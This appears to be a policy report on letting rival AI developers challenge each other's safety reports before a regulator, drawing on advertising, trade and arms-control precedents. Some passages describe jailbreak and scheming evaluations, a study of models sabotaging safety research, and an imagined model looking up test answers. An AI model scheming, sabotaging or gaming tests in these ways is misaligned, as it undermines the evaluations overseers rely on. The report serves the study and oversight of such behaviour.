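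Sometimes both firms prefer that a fault go unreported. Suppose Firm B discovers a way around Firm A's safeguards that also works on its own model. Reporting it would delay Firm A's release, which is worth $50 million to Firm B. But the regulator would probably test Firm B's model next and delay that too, costing Firm B $80 million. So Firm B keeps quiet, even though the two firms have never discussed it. Rivals are least likely to report the faults they share, and comparing their reports tends to miss those faults too.

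### Advocates and neutral investigators

Instead of letting rivals challenge reports, the regulator could investigate alone, which lawyers call an inquisitorial procedure. In an adversarial procedure, the opposing parties bring their evidence to a neutral judge. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) found the adversarial procedure better, even if the judge would be as well informed, on average, as the parties, because the judge can choose which party has to prove its case.

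In a simplified example, a disputed figure in Firm A's report is equally likely to be true or false. Firm A can prove a true figure 90% of the time, and Firm B can disprove a false one 30% of the time. A regulator working alone finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two firms' rates, and otherwise guesses, so it reaches the right answer 80% of the time.

In a challenge, the regulator can also learn from a lack of proof. If neither firm proves its case, the figure is probably false, because Firm A could usually have proved a true one. A regulator that rules against Firm A in these cases will judge 90% of true figures and all false ones correctly, or 95% overall. If it instead accepts the figure unless Firm B disproves it, it will judge all true figures correctly but only 30% of false ones, or 65% overall, which is worse than investigating alone.

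The burden of proof should usually fall on the developer whose report is in dispute. This works for claims that a developer can normally prove if they are true, such as a test score. It works much less well for a claim that a model is safe, because the developer of a safe model might be unable to prove that it is safe.

In this example the regulator would do just as well without Firm B's evidence. Firm B helps by picking out the figure worth disputing, since the regulator can't demand proof of every figure in every report. Shin also reported, in a 1997 working paper of the same title, that improving a party's information brings increasing returns. Giving a rival much more access could therefore be valuable, but a small increase may achieve very little.

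Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would search harder for evidence. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to tighten or loosen the conditions on a model. Each search for evidence favouring one of these changes costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. If the searches find evidence for both changes, or for neither, the regulator leaves the conditions alone. It can't see how hard anyone searched, so it pays the searchers according to its final decision.

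A single investigator who earns a reward whenever the conditions change has a 40% chance of the reward after one search and a 48% chance after two. The second search adds little because its evidence may cancel out what the first search found. The reward has to be at least 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile, and the regulator pays 6 on average. If two advocates instead search for evidence on opposite sides, and each earns a reward only if their side wins, each has a 24% chance of success. A reward of about 4.2 is then enough for each advocate, and the regulator pays 2 in total on average.

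Rival developers may search for evidence without payment from the regulator, because they hope to gain customers. But they also have reason to hide evidence that helps the other side. If the regulator can recognise good evidence, it could pay a neutral laboratory 2.5 for each piece. In the example, this would also cost 2 on average, and the laboratory would have no reason to hide anything.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) found that neither relying on advocates nor using a neutral investigator is always better. In its model, an adversarial judge relies on the most favourable evidence from each side, while a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. Suppose five rounds of testing gave success rates of 10%, 48%, 50%, 51% and 52%. Firm A would present the 10% and Firm B the 52%. A regulator that split the difference would get 31%,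 well below the average of all five rounds, which is about 42%.

How well rivals can challenge each other's reports also depends on how much money they have. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains found that the adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that the parties' wealth limits how much they can investigate. The largest AI developers can afford to test each other's models thoroughly, but a small company might spot a serious error in a large rival's report and be unable to pay for the tests that would prove it.

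### What a rival developer knows

A rival's main advantage is its experience of testing similar models. Its engineers know which software tools help a model with hacking exercises and which settings hold it back. They have also seen their own models fail in ways an official might not think of. A rival that has caught its own model searching the internet for a test's answers will know to look for the same behaviour in a competitor's transcripts.

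Rivals also know how much effort a good result takes, which is especially useful because a regulator may have little idea what is reasonable. If Firm B needed two engineers and three days to raise its own model's score from 10% to 50%, it can explain why Firm A's single afternoon of testing was too short. Firm B may exaggerate how easy the work was, but the regulator can discourage this by holding Firm B's future reports to the standard Firm B proposes for Firm A.

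A rival usually can't examine another company's unreleased models or unpublished tests. It also doesn't know what is in the training data, so it might mistake a real weakness in the other company's model for a weak test. Challenges therefore work well for exposing a wrong score or a weak test of a released model, but poorly for uncovering a hidden result.

A former employee might tell a rival about an unpublished test. The rival would then have to decide whether to use the information, since doing so could expose the source or break a confidentiality agreement. Governments face a similar problem when their evidence against another country comes from spies.

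### Challenges to advertising in the United States

American companies often contest each other's advertisements before the National Advertising Division (NAD). The advertising industry created NAD in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation, according to BBB National Programs, which runs it. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) describes the system as voluntary and cheaper than going to court. A company starts a case by sending NAD a letter about a competitor's claims, and NAD decides whether the claims are truthful and whether the advertiser has evidence for them. The burden of proof is largely on the advertiser, as Shin's argument implies it should be.

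NAD can't fine anyone. If an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow a decision, NAD refers the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which may take action, as BBB National Programs explains.

BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 143 cases that NAD closed in 2025. Competitors had brought 106 of them. Of those 106, 23 checked compliance with earlier decisions, 12 closed for administrative reasons and 6 went to the government. Of the remaining 65, NAD found the claims fully supported in 5 and partly supported in 19. In the other 41, NAD recommended changing or dropping the claims, or the advertiser agreed to do so.

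At least part of the challenged advertising therefore failed in 60 of 65 cases, or 92%. Competitors challenge the claims they expect to defeat, and the high rate suggests that they choose well, so it doesn't show that most advertisements are misleading. Advertisers and challengers can appeal. In the eight appeals listed with a result, the review board upheld NAD's decision six times, upheld it in part once and overturned it once.

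The telephone companies AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon brought many of the cases, often against one another. The mouthwash sellers GuruNanda and Oral Essentials also challenged each other. Fear of retaliation evidently doesn't stop companies from using the system. Many also want quick decisions. Kilpatrick's *NAD 2024 Annual Report* notes that filings under NAD's fast procedure nearly tripled in three years.

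However, competitors don't challenge some claims. NAD starts about a fifth of its cases itself, partly to cover new issues and claims that consumers can't judge. Its 2025 cases about Microsoft 365 Copilot and Apple Intelligence both began this way. In one AI case, NAD found that a study of how productive people felt didn't support a claim about how productive they were. NAD's 2025 list of cases includes no challenge by one developer of leading AI models against another, although these companies often advertise their models' abilities. This is a reason to doubt that they would be quick to challenge each other's safety reports.

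In the US, companies can also sue competitors over misleading advertising under the Lanham Act. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, used the law to sue Coca-Cola over a juice whose label prominently displayed the words "pomegranate blueberry". Those juices made up less than 1% of the drink, according to the ABA Journal's *POM Wonderful may sue over competitor's juice label, despite FDA regulation*. Coca-Cola argued that only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could police the label, but in 2014 all eight Supreme Court justices who took part sided with POM.

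The US Supreme Court reasoned that private lawsuits complement the FDA's work. The FDA doesn't necessarily pursue every objectionable label, so blocking such suits could leave the public with less protection, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co* (2014). The Court also thought that competitors' awareness of unfair practices might be "far more immediate and accurate" than officials', as quoted in McDermott's *Competitors Can Bring Suit Against FDA-Regulated Labels*.

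The Court was talking mainly about knowledge of markets and customers, whereas AI developers would contribute knowledge of testing. The argument still carries over fairly well, because a safety regulator can't pursue every doubtful claim either. The ruling also left the FDA's own powers intact, and a safety regulator should likewise use challenges to supplement its own investigations.

### Challenges to farm subsidies at the World Trade Organization

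Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) report their farm subsidies to its Committee on Agriculture. If a member thinks another has supplied incorrect or incomplete information, it can file its own version, called a counter-notification (National Law Review, *United States Issues WTO Counter Notification Against India’s Market Price Support*, 2018). This closely resembles an AI developer challenging a rival's safety report, because the challenger disputes what another member has reported about itself.

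For 23 years, nobody used the procedure in that committee. In May 2018 the United States filed the first counter-notification, about India's support for wheat and rice. India had agreed to keep this kind of support within 10% of the value of each crop. Third World Network reports that the United States put the support for wheat at over 60%.

The United States used only public information to challenge India's report. According to USTR's *United States Issues First-Ever WTO Counter Notification Against India’s Market Price Support* (2018), the United States questioned how much of the harvest India had counted, how India had converted currencies and why it had left out bonuses paid by Indian states. India had also omitted the total value of the crops, which other members needed to check whether India was within the limit.

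Such choices can greatly change the answer. Suppose a government guarantees farmers $50 a tonne more than the reference price, and the harvest is 100 tonnes worth $200 each. If the calculation covers the whole harvest, the support is $5,000, or 25% of the crop's value. If it covers only the 40 tonnes that the government bought, the support is $2,000, or 10%. Two countries could agree on every fact about the harvest and still disagree about whether the government broke the limit. AI developers could have the same dispute over how many attempts to count in a test.

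The United States and Canada filed another challenge in 2019, contesting India's figures for chickpeas, lentils and other pulses (USTR's *United States Issues WTO Counter Notification Concerning India’s Market Price Support* (2019)). The United States and several other countries filed again on rice and wheat in 2023 and 2024. USA Rice's *USTR Files Fourth WTO Counter Notification Against India’s Rice and Wheat Subsidies* (2026) reports a fourth filing on those crops in March 2026, which put support for rice at 86% of the crop's value in 2023/24.

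India has rejected the accusations, and in 2024 its representative called that year's filing inaccurate and selective, according to Sen's *India rejects US, Australia allegation of under-reporting MSP for rice, wheat*. The committee discusses a counter-notification but doesn't rule on whose calculation is right. After eight years, the two sides still disagree about the method.

The filings may have improved India's reporting. USA Rice's *USTR Takes a Third Swing at India, with New Allies* (2024) credits them with making India report its rice support more regularly, but this is fairly weak evidence because USA Rice represents American rice growers, who want the campaign to succeed. India now admits to exceeding the limit for rice. *India notifies excess rice subsidies to WTO, expands PSH coverage* (Kanth, 2026) says that in April 2026 India reported about $7.6 billion of support for 2024–25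 but argued that a WTO exception for food stockpiles protects it. Regular reports help everyone see the size of the problem, but a safety regulator would also need the power to decide who is right and order a correction.

### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a much stronger right. A government that suspects another member of cheating can request an inspection of any site in that country, including one the country never declared. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, with no limit on the number of inspectors (Tucker, 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The treaty organisation's Executive Council can block a request only by a large majority vote.

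No government requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

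According to Tucker, whether a government requests an inspection depends partly on politics, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the other country will demand an inspection in return. The inspectors may also fail to find clear proof. Because the first inspection would attract enormous attention, a poor result could weaken the whole treaty.

Secrecy at the inspected site is probably a smaller obstacle than it seems. British officials who ran trial inspections at government sites concluded that every building, however sensitive, could allow some form of access. Several other countries have held trials, so governments have some idea of how an inspection would work.

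Governments have used milder methods instead. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the OPCW treated many failures to carry out the treaty as problems to fix together, and avoided calling them "non-compliance" so as not to create hostility. Trapp thinks this cooperative approach worked well until attackers used chemical weapons in the Syrian war. France's mission to the OPCW submitted a joint request for clarification in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The OPCW has also sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere at members' request.

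*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have used the stronger right and requested a challenge inspection in 2018, instead of launching airstrikes after the chemical attack in Douma.

The record doesn't show how much the right to request an inspection has deterred cheating. A government might decide against building a secret weapons plant because inspectors could come, even if nobody ever requests an inspection. But officials and analysts were already worried in 2002 that the threat of inspection would stop being believable if it went unused. Staying ready to inspect also takes work. The OPCW trains inspectors every year, and in May 2025, 51 member states still hadn't said where an inspection team could enter the country.

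### Why companies challenge and governments hesitate

| | Advertising challenges | WTO counter-notifications | Challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 106 competitor cases closed in 2025 | At least five against India since 2018 | None from 1997 to July 2025 |
| Typical evidence | The advertisement and the product | Public statistics | Often secret intelligence |
| Main benefit to the challenger | Sales | Pressure on a competing exporter | Security, shared with other countries |
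| Possible result | The advertiser changes or drops the claim | Discussion in a committee | Sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council |

The totals aren't directly comparable, since companies publish far more advertisements than governments build suspected weapons plants, but the pattern is clear enough to be useful. Challengers come forward when the evidence is easy to get, they keep the benefit themselves, and the accusation is fairly mild.

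Most of the benefit of a successful challenge has to go to the challenger, because preparing a case costs money. Suppose a successful challenge to Firm A's report would cost $15 million to prepare and bring its four rivals $40 million in extra sales, divided equally. None of them would file, because each would gain only $10 million. An advertisement that compares one phone network unfavourably with another mostly harms the network it criticises, which therefore has a good reason to challenge it. A weak safety report mostly endangers the public, so rivals have less reason to challenge it.

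A severe penalty can reduce the number of challenges. If every challenge were an accusation of fraud that could stop Firm A's sales, Firm B would expect a long dispute and retaliation. Firm B might file more readily if a successful challenge normally led to a retest or a correction. The regulator could still impose heavier penalties if its own investigation found deliberate deception.

Rivals can challenge some claims in a safety report more easily than others. If Firm A publishes a test score for a model on sale, Firm B can often run the test itself and may win customers by showing that the score is wrong. But if Firm A understates the risk from a model it uses only internally, Firm B may never find out, or may know only from a source it can't reveal.

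A regulator should let rivals challenge specific claims about released models, and the developer that made the claim should bear the burden of proof. Allowing challenges is worthwhile even if rivals rarely make them, provided the regulator doesn't cut its own testing because it expects frequent challenges. For internal models, the regulator has to rely mainly on its own inspectors and on employees willing to talk to them.

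## Conducting a challenge

A challenge has to produce an answer while the disputed model is still in use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a six-month case could easily end after the developer had replaced the model. The time limits suggested below add up to 30 working days, or six weeks.

AI developers have never been through a procedure quite like this. The closest precedent is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

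### The 2025 test between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their reports together on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both also ran the tests on their own models for comparison, according to heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* They used the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, and each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests.

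OpenAI (2025) first tested whether the models followed their instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, the user tried to extract a secret password, and both Claude models and o3 protected it every time.

OpenAI then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of this gap came from the automatic grader's mistakes. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide discrimination against families and disabled people. Claude Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure. The grader tended to make such mistakes when a model redirected a request instead of flatly refusing, and made them more often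 with the Claude models.

With web browsing switched off, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions, so they gave few false answers. OpenAI's o3 declined far less often and, in a test about real people, gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. A challenger could change the refusal rate a great deal just by choosing the topics. In another test, both Claude models declined about a third of the history questions, but Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the music questions.

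OpenAI also looked for scheming, in which a model deceives people to reach a goal. It ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates overall, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Anthropic concentrated on simulated situations in which a model could do harm. Agents based on Claude held thousands of conversations with the models and carried out 50 longer investigations of each one. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. In extreme cases, o3 refused inappropriately about 4% of the time and Sonnet 4 less than 1%. These figures aren't comparable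 with OpenAI's 70%, because the two companies counted refusals of very different requests.

Neither set of tests was neutral. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to score the results, and most of its tests used software that didn't follow OpenAI's API recommendations, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models perform worse. OpenAI had designed almost all of its scheming scenarios to expose weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI warned that it wasn't attempting "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons".

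Both companies published results that were unflattering to themselves, which is encouraging, but they were cooperating. They had agreed to the exercise in advance, covered only released models, and weren't disputing any statement in each other's safety reports. There was also no adjudicator. OpenAI itself found and explained the grader's errors, to Anthropic's benefit. A company that wanted to delay a rival's release might have published the raw scores. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, so by the time the reports came out, they described models that OpenAI had begun to replace.

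The two companies nearly tested each other's models again. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had discussed a binding agreement. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each would get API access to the other's models already on sale, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

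*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. Ehsan points out that a tester learns where its rival's model breaks and could train a cheaper copy on the outputs. A written warning from a rival would also increase a company's liability if it released the model anyway. A company that volunteers for testing takes on these risks while its competitors avoid them, so Ehsan thinks the arrangement would have to be compulsory. That seems right, at least for testing that a company doesn't want.

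Anthropic (2026) has tested rivals' released models. Its July study covers at least 14 models from six developers, including Anthropic. The company designed the tests and judged the results, so the study resembles the evidence a challenger would file, but it includes no reply or retest.

### Who may file, and about which statements

A regulator should probably accept formal challenges only from developers that publish safety reports themselves. Each challenge obliges the accused firm to answer within days and occupies a laboratory for two weeks, so a large number would be hard to manage. Developers that publish reports have the skills to prepare a case, and the regulator can hold them to the standard they propose for others. Independent researchers and customers find faults too, and they usually have no sales to gain. They and others can send in evidence, and the regulator can open a case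 of its own.

Developers should be able to file jointly. In the earlier example, a case costs $15 million but would bring each of four rivals only $10 million, so none would file alone. If two of them filed together, each would pay $7.5 million and gain $10 million. They should tell the regulator first and discuss only the case, because talks about testing could turn into an agreement to keep tests weak.

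Challengers should also disclose their financial ties. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic as well, as Ehsan notes, so it has an interest in any dispute between them.

A statement should be open to challenge if it appears in a published safety report, concerns a model on the market, and is specific enough for a test or document to contradict it. Scores, test conditions, measurements of the safeguards and claims about who tested what all qualify. The developer's overall judgement that the risk is acceptable does not, because no retest can settle it, but a rival can challenge the figures behind it. If the complaint is about an omission, the challenger has to name what is missing and explain why the missing information would change a reader's mind.

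Developers may respond to this rule by writing vaguely. It would help if rivals could also file a simpler request, asking the regulator to order the developer to supply the number or settings behind a vague sentence. The developer could comply in five working days, since it wouldn't need to run new tests.

Some faults take months to appear, which is a good reason to accept challenges for as long as the model is on sale. But a rival might then save its evidence for the week of a big launch. To prevent this, the regulator could require the rival to file within 20 working days of the first test run that contradicted the report, and could check the date in the rival's logs.

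### What the challenger has to file

If the regulator demands proof at the start, it will turn away valid challenges that can be proven only with the laboratory's deeper access. If it demands very little, the accused firm and the laboratory will waste time on mistaken challenges. A sensible compromise is to require complete information but not proof.

The filing should quote the disputed sentence and identify the model version and test dates. It should include the tasks, software, settings, scoring rules and records of every run, including those that favour the accused firm. The challenger should also read a sample of the transcripts before filing, because the case could otherwise rest on the kind of grading errors that OpenAI found in 2025.

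The gap also has to be larger than chance would explain. If two firms each ran 40 exercises once, results of 10% and 50% would be far enough apart, but results of 10% and 25% wouldn't be.

The regulator should need only two working days to check that the filing is complete, because it isn't yet deciding who is right. When it accepts a case, it tells the accused firm to preserve the model version and the test records. If the filing suggests an immediate danger to the public, the laboratory should start work the same day.

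### The accused firm's reply

Five working days is a reasonable time for the accused firm to respond, because it already has the records of its own test. The firm will want several weeks, since its engineers may be busy with the next release and its lawyers will want to review the response closely, but customers would spend those weeks relying on a report that may be wrong.

The firm can concede, which should be an attractive option. The firm would correct its report and avoid a retest, and the regulator would investigate further only if it suspected deliberate deception. Sometimes the firm will instead have a simple explanation, such as that the challenger tested a later version.

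A firm that contests the case has to hand over its records and say how to run its model properly, so that the model is tested fairly. When the US and UK AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, the model had trouble using software tools. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* explains that the institutes changed their software to help o1 recover from errors, and that a better-optimised version of o1 might still have scored higher.

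The firm should write a full reply for the regulator and a version without trade secrets for the challenger. If it doesn't reply, the retest can go ahead on the challenger's terms.

### Access to the model

Deep access would help the challenger find more faults. In 2025, for example, some of Anthropic's tests required writing the beginning of a model's answer, which OpenAI's API didn't let outsiders do. But deep access would also show the challenger its rival's weaknesses and make copying easier. The challenger should therefore get only an ordinary customer's access, and the neutral laboratory should get the deeper access.

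Ordinary access is often enough to begin a case about what a model can do. If Firm B tests Firm A's model with the safeguards on and it succeeds at 50% of hacking exercises, it can presumably do at least as well with them off. Firm B could conclude very little from a low score, since the safeguards may have blocked the model.

For the retest, the laboratory needs the safeguards off if Firm A claims that its model lacks an ability, and on, in the form that customers get, if Firm A claims that they stop 95% of attacks. The laboratory also needs the model's written reasoning and the same access to every model it compares. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could recognise a test. They had the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not that of GPT-5. A judge comparing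 GPT-5 with the others would have to allow for this difference.

A developer's terms of service can prevent a rival from challenging its safety report. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 that it had cut off OpenAI's access to its API. Anthropic said that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using its programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it had used its access for standard benchmarking and safety improvements. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic's terms prohibit using its models to develop competing products, but that the company said it would continue to allow benchmarking and safety evaluations. Comparing a rival's model with your own can serve both product development and safety evaluation, so the firm being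 challenged shouldn't decide which purpose the challenger has.

The law should override such terms for tests that prepare a challenge. If the accused firm knows which account the tests come from, it could apply stricter safeguards to that account. If it doesn't know, it may mistake the tests for an attack and close the account. The challenger could register the account with the regulator, which would keep it secret and could order the accused firm to restore access. In return, the challenger should accept a limit on the number of requests. When the case ends, it should give its records to the regulator and delete its own copies. These conditions would leave it with much less material for training its own model.

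The accused firm may also try to control what the laboratory publishes. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worry about trade secrets. The worry is legitimate, but a firm shouldn't be able to veto a finding against it. The laboratory should work under contract to the regulator, and the regulator should decide which of the firm's proposed deletions to accept.

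A neutral laboratory may be hard to find. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about both the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body might write useful tests, but it would be a poor judge of a dispute between its founders. A government institute is a safer choice if it didn't help produce the disputed result.

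### Running the test without revealing secrets

Firm B may have spent months writing its test and won't want Firm A to train a model on it. Firm A won't want Firm B to see how its model behaves without safeguards. A neutral laboratory can run the test without showing either firm the other's secrets.

Firm B first gives the laboratory its tasks, software and scoring rules in a sealed file. The laboratory calculates the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the contents, and sends it to both firms. Firm A provides the model version named in its report. To check the version, the laboratory can ask this model and the product on sale the same harmless questions, with the safeguards on in both, and compare the answers.

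Deciding where the model should run is harder. If it runs on Firm A's computers, Firm A may be able to read the tasks. If it runs at the laboratory, Firm A has to hand over the model, and someone who broke in could steal it. Most disputes probably don't justify that risk. The laboratory could instead use a private connection to Firm A's computers, have an inspector confirm that Firm A isn't recording the session, and mix the real tasks with decoys. Firm A might still learn something about the tasks, so Firm B should replace its most valuable ones afterwards.

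The laboratory first tries Firm B's test on a third company's model that it has already measured. If the score is far from what the laboratory expected, the test is probably faulty. The laboratory then runs the test twice on Firm A's model, once exactly as Firm B filed it and once with the changes Firm A requested. Neither firm's model should grade the answers, and people should check a sample of the grades.

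The laboratory has to use Firm B's own tasks, because even similar ones can give a different result. In the 2024 tests, o1 led on the US institute's 40 hacking exercises, solving 45% compared with 35% for the best of the other models, but trailed on the UK institute's "apprentice" level exercises, solving 36% compared with 46%. Chance may explain some of this, since NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error.

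After the retest, Firm A receives the transcripts of its own model with the details of the tasks removed. Firm B receives the scores, settings and margins of error, but no transcripts. These limits would make it hard for either firm to dispute the findings, so each should be able to appoint an outside expert who sees everything but may not pass it on. Courts use similar arrangements in trade secret cases.

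Ten working days should be enough to retest one statement. Running 40 exercises ten times each, at up to four hours per run, would take at most 1,600 machine-hours, which 40 machines working in parallel would finish in under two days. The laboratory would spend most of the ten days setting up the test and reading transcripts. The experts would then have three working days to comment on the laboratory's draft.

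### Decision, correction and publication

The laboratory should report what it measured, and the regulator should then have five working days to decide the case. Letting the laboratory decide would be quicker, but it would then be judging complaints about its own work.

The regulator needs to be able to find a challenged statement correct, false, misleading or unsupported. Upholding or rejecting the challenge isn't enough, because a figure can be accurate and still mislead. "Unsupported" is for cases in which the retest can't show who is right. The accused firm has to support its own claims, so in these cases it should mark the statement as unconfirmed, but nobody should treat this as a finding of dishonesty.

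The regulator should normally keep the case confidential until the decision, because publishing the accusation as soon as it arrives would let a rival damage a launch just by filing. It should make an exception if customers or others need an early warning to protect themselves. It should publish every decision, including those that clear the accused firm. Elon Musk has said that if a company released a model after a rival's warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous", as Ehsan reports. A public decision would at least establish whether the warning was justified.

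The firm should correct its report within five working days and leave the old wording visible, so that readers can see what changed. If the firm appeals, it should still publish the correction on time, with a note that it is appealing. Waiting for the outcome could keep the firm from losing customers over a mistaken correction, but the model could be out of use before the appeal ends.

Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. The UK institute withheld its findings on o1's biological abilities, while its US counterpart published a summary of its findings. In a challenge, the public needs to know which statement was wrong, in which direction and roughly by how much. The regulator can usually publish this without revealing the test tasks or the model's answers. If even the size of the error would help an attacker, the regulator can publish only the verdict and let a security-cleared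 outside expert review the rest.

### An imagined challenge

Firm A reports that its new model, with the safeguards off, tried each of 40 hacking exercises ten times and succeeded in 10% of the attempts. The firm adds that this is close to the most the model can do. Firm B registers an account with the regulator, buys ordinary access, runs the same exercises with its own software and gets a success rate of 50%.

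Firm B files its challenge on the first working day, with the records of all 400 runs. The regulator accepts the case on the second day and orders Firm A to preserve the model. On day 7, Firm A replies that its figure is correct. It argues that Firm B used unusual software, which makes the model keep notes and retry failed steps, and that the model could have found some of the answers online. Firm A asks the laboratory to block internet access.

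The laboratory first runs Firm B's test on a third company's model, which had scored 30% in an earlier measurement. The model scores 31%, so the test seems sound. Firm A's model scores 11% with Firm A's software and settings, and 49% with Firm B's. The transcripts show that the model did look up some of the answers. Its score with Firm B's software is 42% when the laboratory blocks internet access, as Firm A asked.

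The laboratory finishes on day 17, and the experts comment by day 20. Firm A's expert says that nobody could have expected the firm to use Firm B's methods. The regulator finds that researchers had published those methods four months before Firm A ran its test. On day 25, the regulator decides that the 10% figure is accurate but that the claim about the model's maximum capability is misleading. It also finds that Firm B's 50% figure was too high.

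By day 30, Firm A has added the 42% figure to its report and begun reassessing whether its safeguards are strong enough for a model with that ability. The regulator publishes its decision but leaves out two exercises that exploit an unrepaired software flaw. Firm B had also reported 50% for its own model, using the same software with internet access, so the regulator asks Firm B how many of those answers its model found online.

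## Screening out abusive challenges and dealing with silence

In the imagined case, Firm B's challenge was largely right. But a company might also file a challenge it expects to lose, because the process itself would hurt its rival. A challenge is abusive if a company files it to harm a rival rather than because it has merit. The regulator has to discourage abusive challenges without deterring companies that have sound ones and may already be reluctant to file.

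### How a losing challenge can pay

Suppose Firm A is about to release a new model when Firm B challenges its latest safety report, and the regulator delays the release for six weeks until the challenge is over. Even if Firm B loses, it keeps some customers during the delay. Firm A pays lawyers, its engineers spend part of that time assembling records, and customers who hear about the accusation may buy from another company. If the procedure also lets Firm B read Firm A's transcripts, Firm B learns how its rival's model works.

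Economists have studied this problem mainly in American antitrust law, which lets a company sue a competitor for three times the damage it suffered. In *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition*, Baumol and Ordover (1985) argued that firms can use such suits to protect themselves from competition. According to the Cato Institute's *Private Antitrust Enforcement*, critics also say that triple damages encourage nuisance suits meant to extract a large settlement.

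The threat of scrutiny is sometimes enough to make a company settle a dispute. *The Strategic Abuse of the Antitrust Laws* (McAfee and Vakkur, 2004) describes a dispute between the computer maker Digital Equipment and the chip maker Intel, during which the FTC began a broad inquiry into Intel. Intel settled with Digital to avoid further scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Companies also sue to gain time. *Private v. public antitrust enforcement* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2008) notes that the target of a hostile takeover often sues the buyer to delay the takeover while it prepares its defences.

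It is hard to say how common such abuse is. *Misuse of the Antitrust Laws* (Snyder and Kauper, 1991) examined 74 cases in which companies sued competitors, from a sample of more than 1,900 private antitrust cases filed between 1973 and 1983. Many of the companies complained that a competitor had shut them out of a market, but most of these complaints didn't appear to meet the economic conditions for harm to competition. However, the court files used in the study were incomplete, and a company can bring a weak case in good faith.

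They were also surprised to find so many competitors suing over restraints such as price-fixing. If two firms agree to raise their prices, a third firm usually benefits, because it can raise its own price or take their customers. It has more reason to complain when a rival becomes more efficient, even though that benefits customers. AI developers may likewise be keenest to challenge whichever model is winning their customers, which may not be the most dangerous one.

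None of this justifies keeping competitors out altogether. Private antitrust suits in the United States outnumbered government suits nine to one between 1970 and 1995, and Lancieri (2026), in *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, considers the role of private suits irreplaceable.

### Petitions against generic drugs

The best evidence of what happens when a challenge can delay a competitor comes from the FDA, which approves generics, the cheaper equivalents of brand-name drugs. Since the 1970s, anyone has been able to file a citizen petition asking the FDA, for example, to require more safety tests before it approves a generic. Keeping a generic off the market for even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the brand-name company, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017).

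In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti (2016) studied all 124 petitions filed between 2011 and 2015 against generic drugs awaiting FDA approval. Of the 118 filers, 108 were brand-name companies. The FDA had decided 109 of the petitions, granting 9 and denying 100 (92%).

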